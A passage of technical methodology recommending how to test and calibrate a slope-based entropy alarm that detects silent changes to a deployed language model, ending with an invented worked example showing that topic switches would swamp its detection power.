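3. **Use known model changes as positive cases.** Fine-tuned and pruned versions like those in TinyChange provide changes of graded size. Quantised models, hidden instructions and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 would add realistic ones.
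4. **Set the threshold on separate negative cases.** *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitoring system for models that choose between options, sets its alarms so that at most 5 per cent of streams without any shift raise one. It tracks changes in the input separately. A slope alarm has no such separate check, so its calibration data must include topic changes.
5. **State the false positive rate for each kind of topic change.** A low average can hide a high rate for moves from prose to code. Each kind needs its own large set of cases, because a rate based on only a few false alarms is imprecise.
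6. **Compare the slope with simpler measures on the same replies.** These should include the mean, the difference between the two halves of the window, and surprisal minus entropy. Prompts matched on perplexity, as in the CUSUM experiments, would make a harder extra test.

In the invented example, the switch from essay to script produces an average slope of 2.9 standard errors. An alarm that flagged only 1 per cent of such switches would need a threshold of about 5.2 standard errors. It would also catch only 1 per cent of faults that lowered entropy by 0.7 nats, as the switch does. To be caught 80 per cent of the time, a fault would have to lower entropy by about 1.5 nats, which is more than the 1.1 nats the prose had to begin with.
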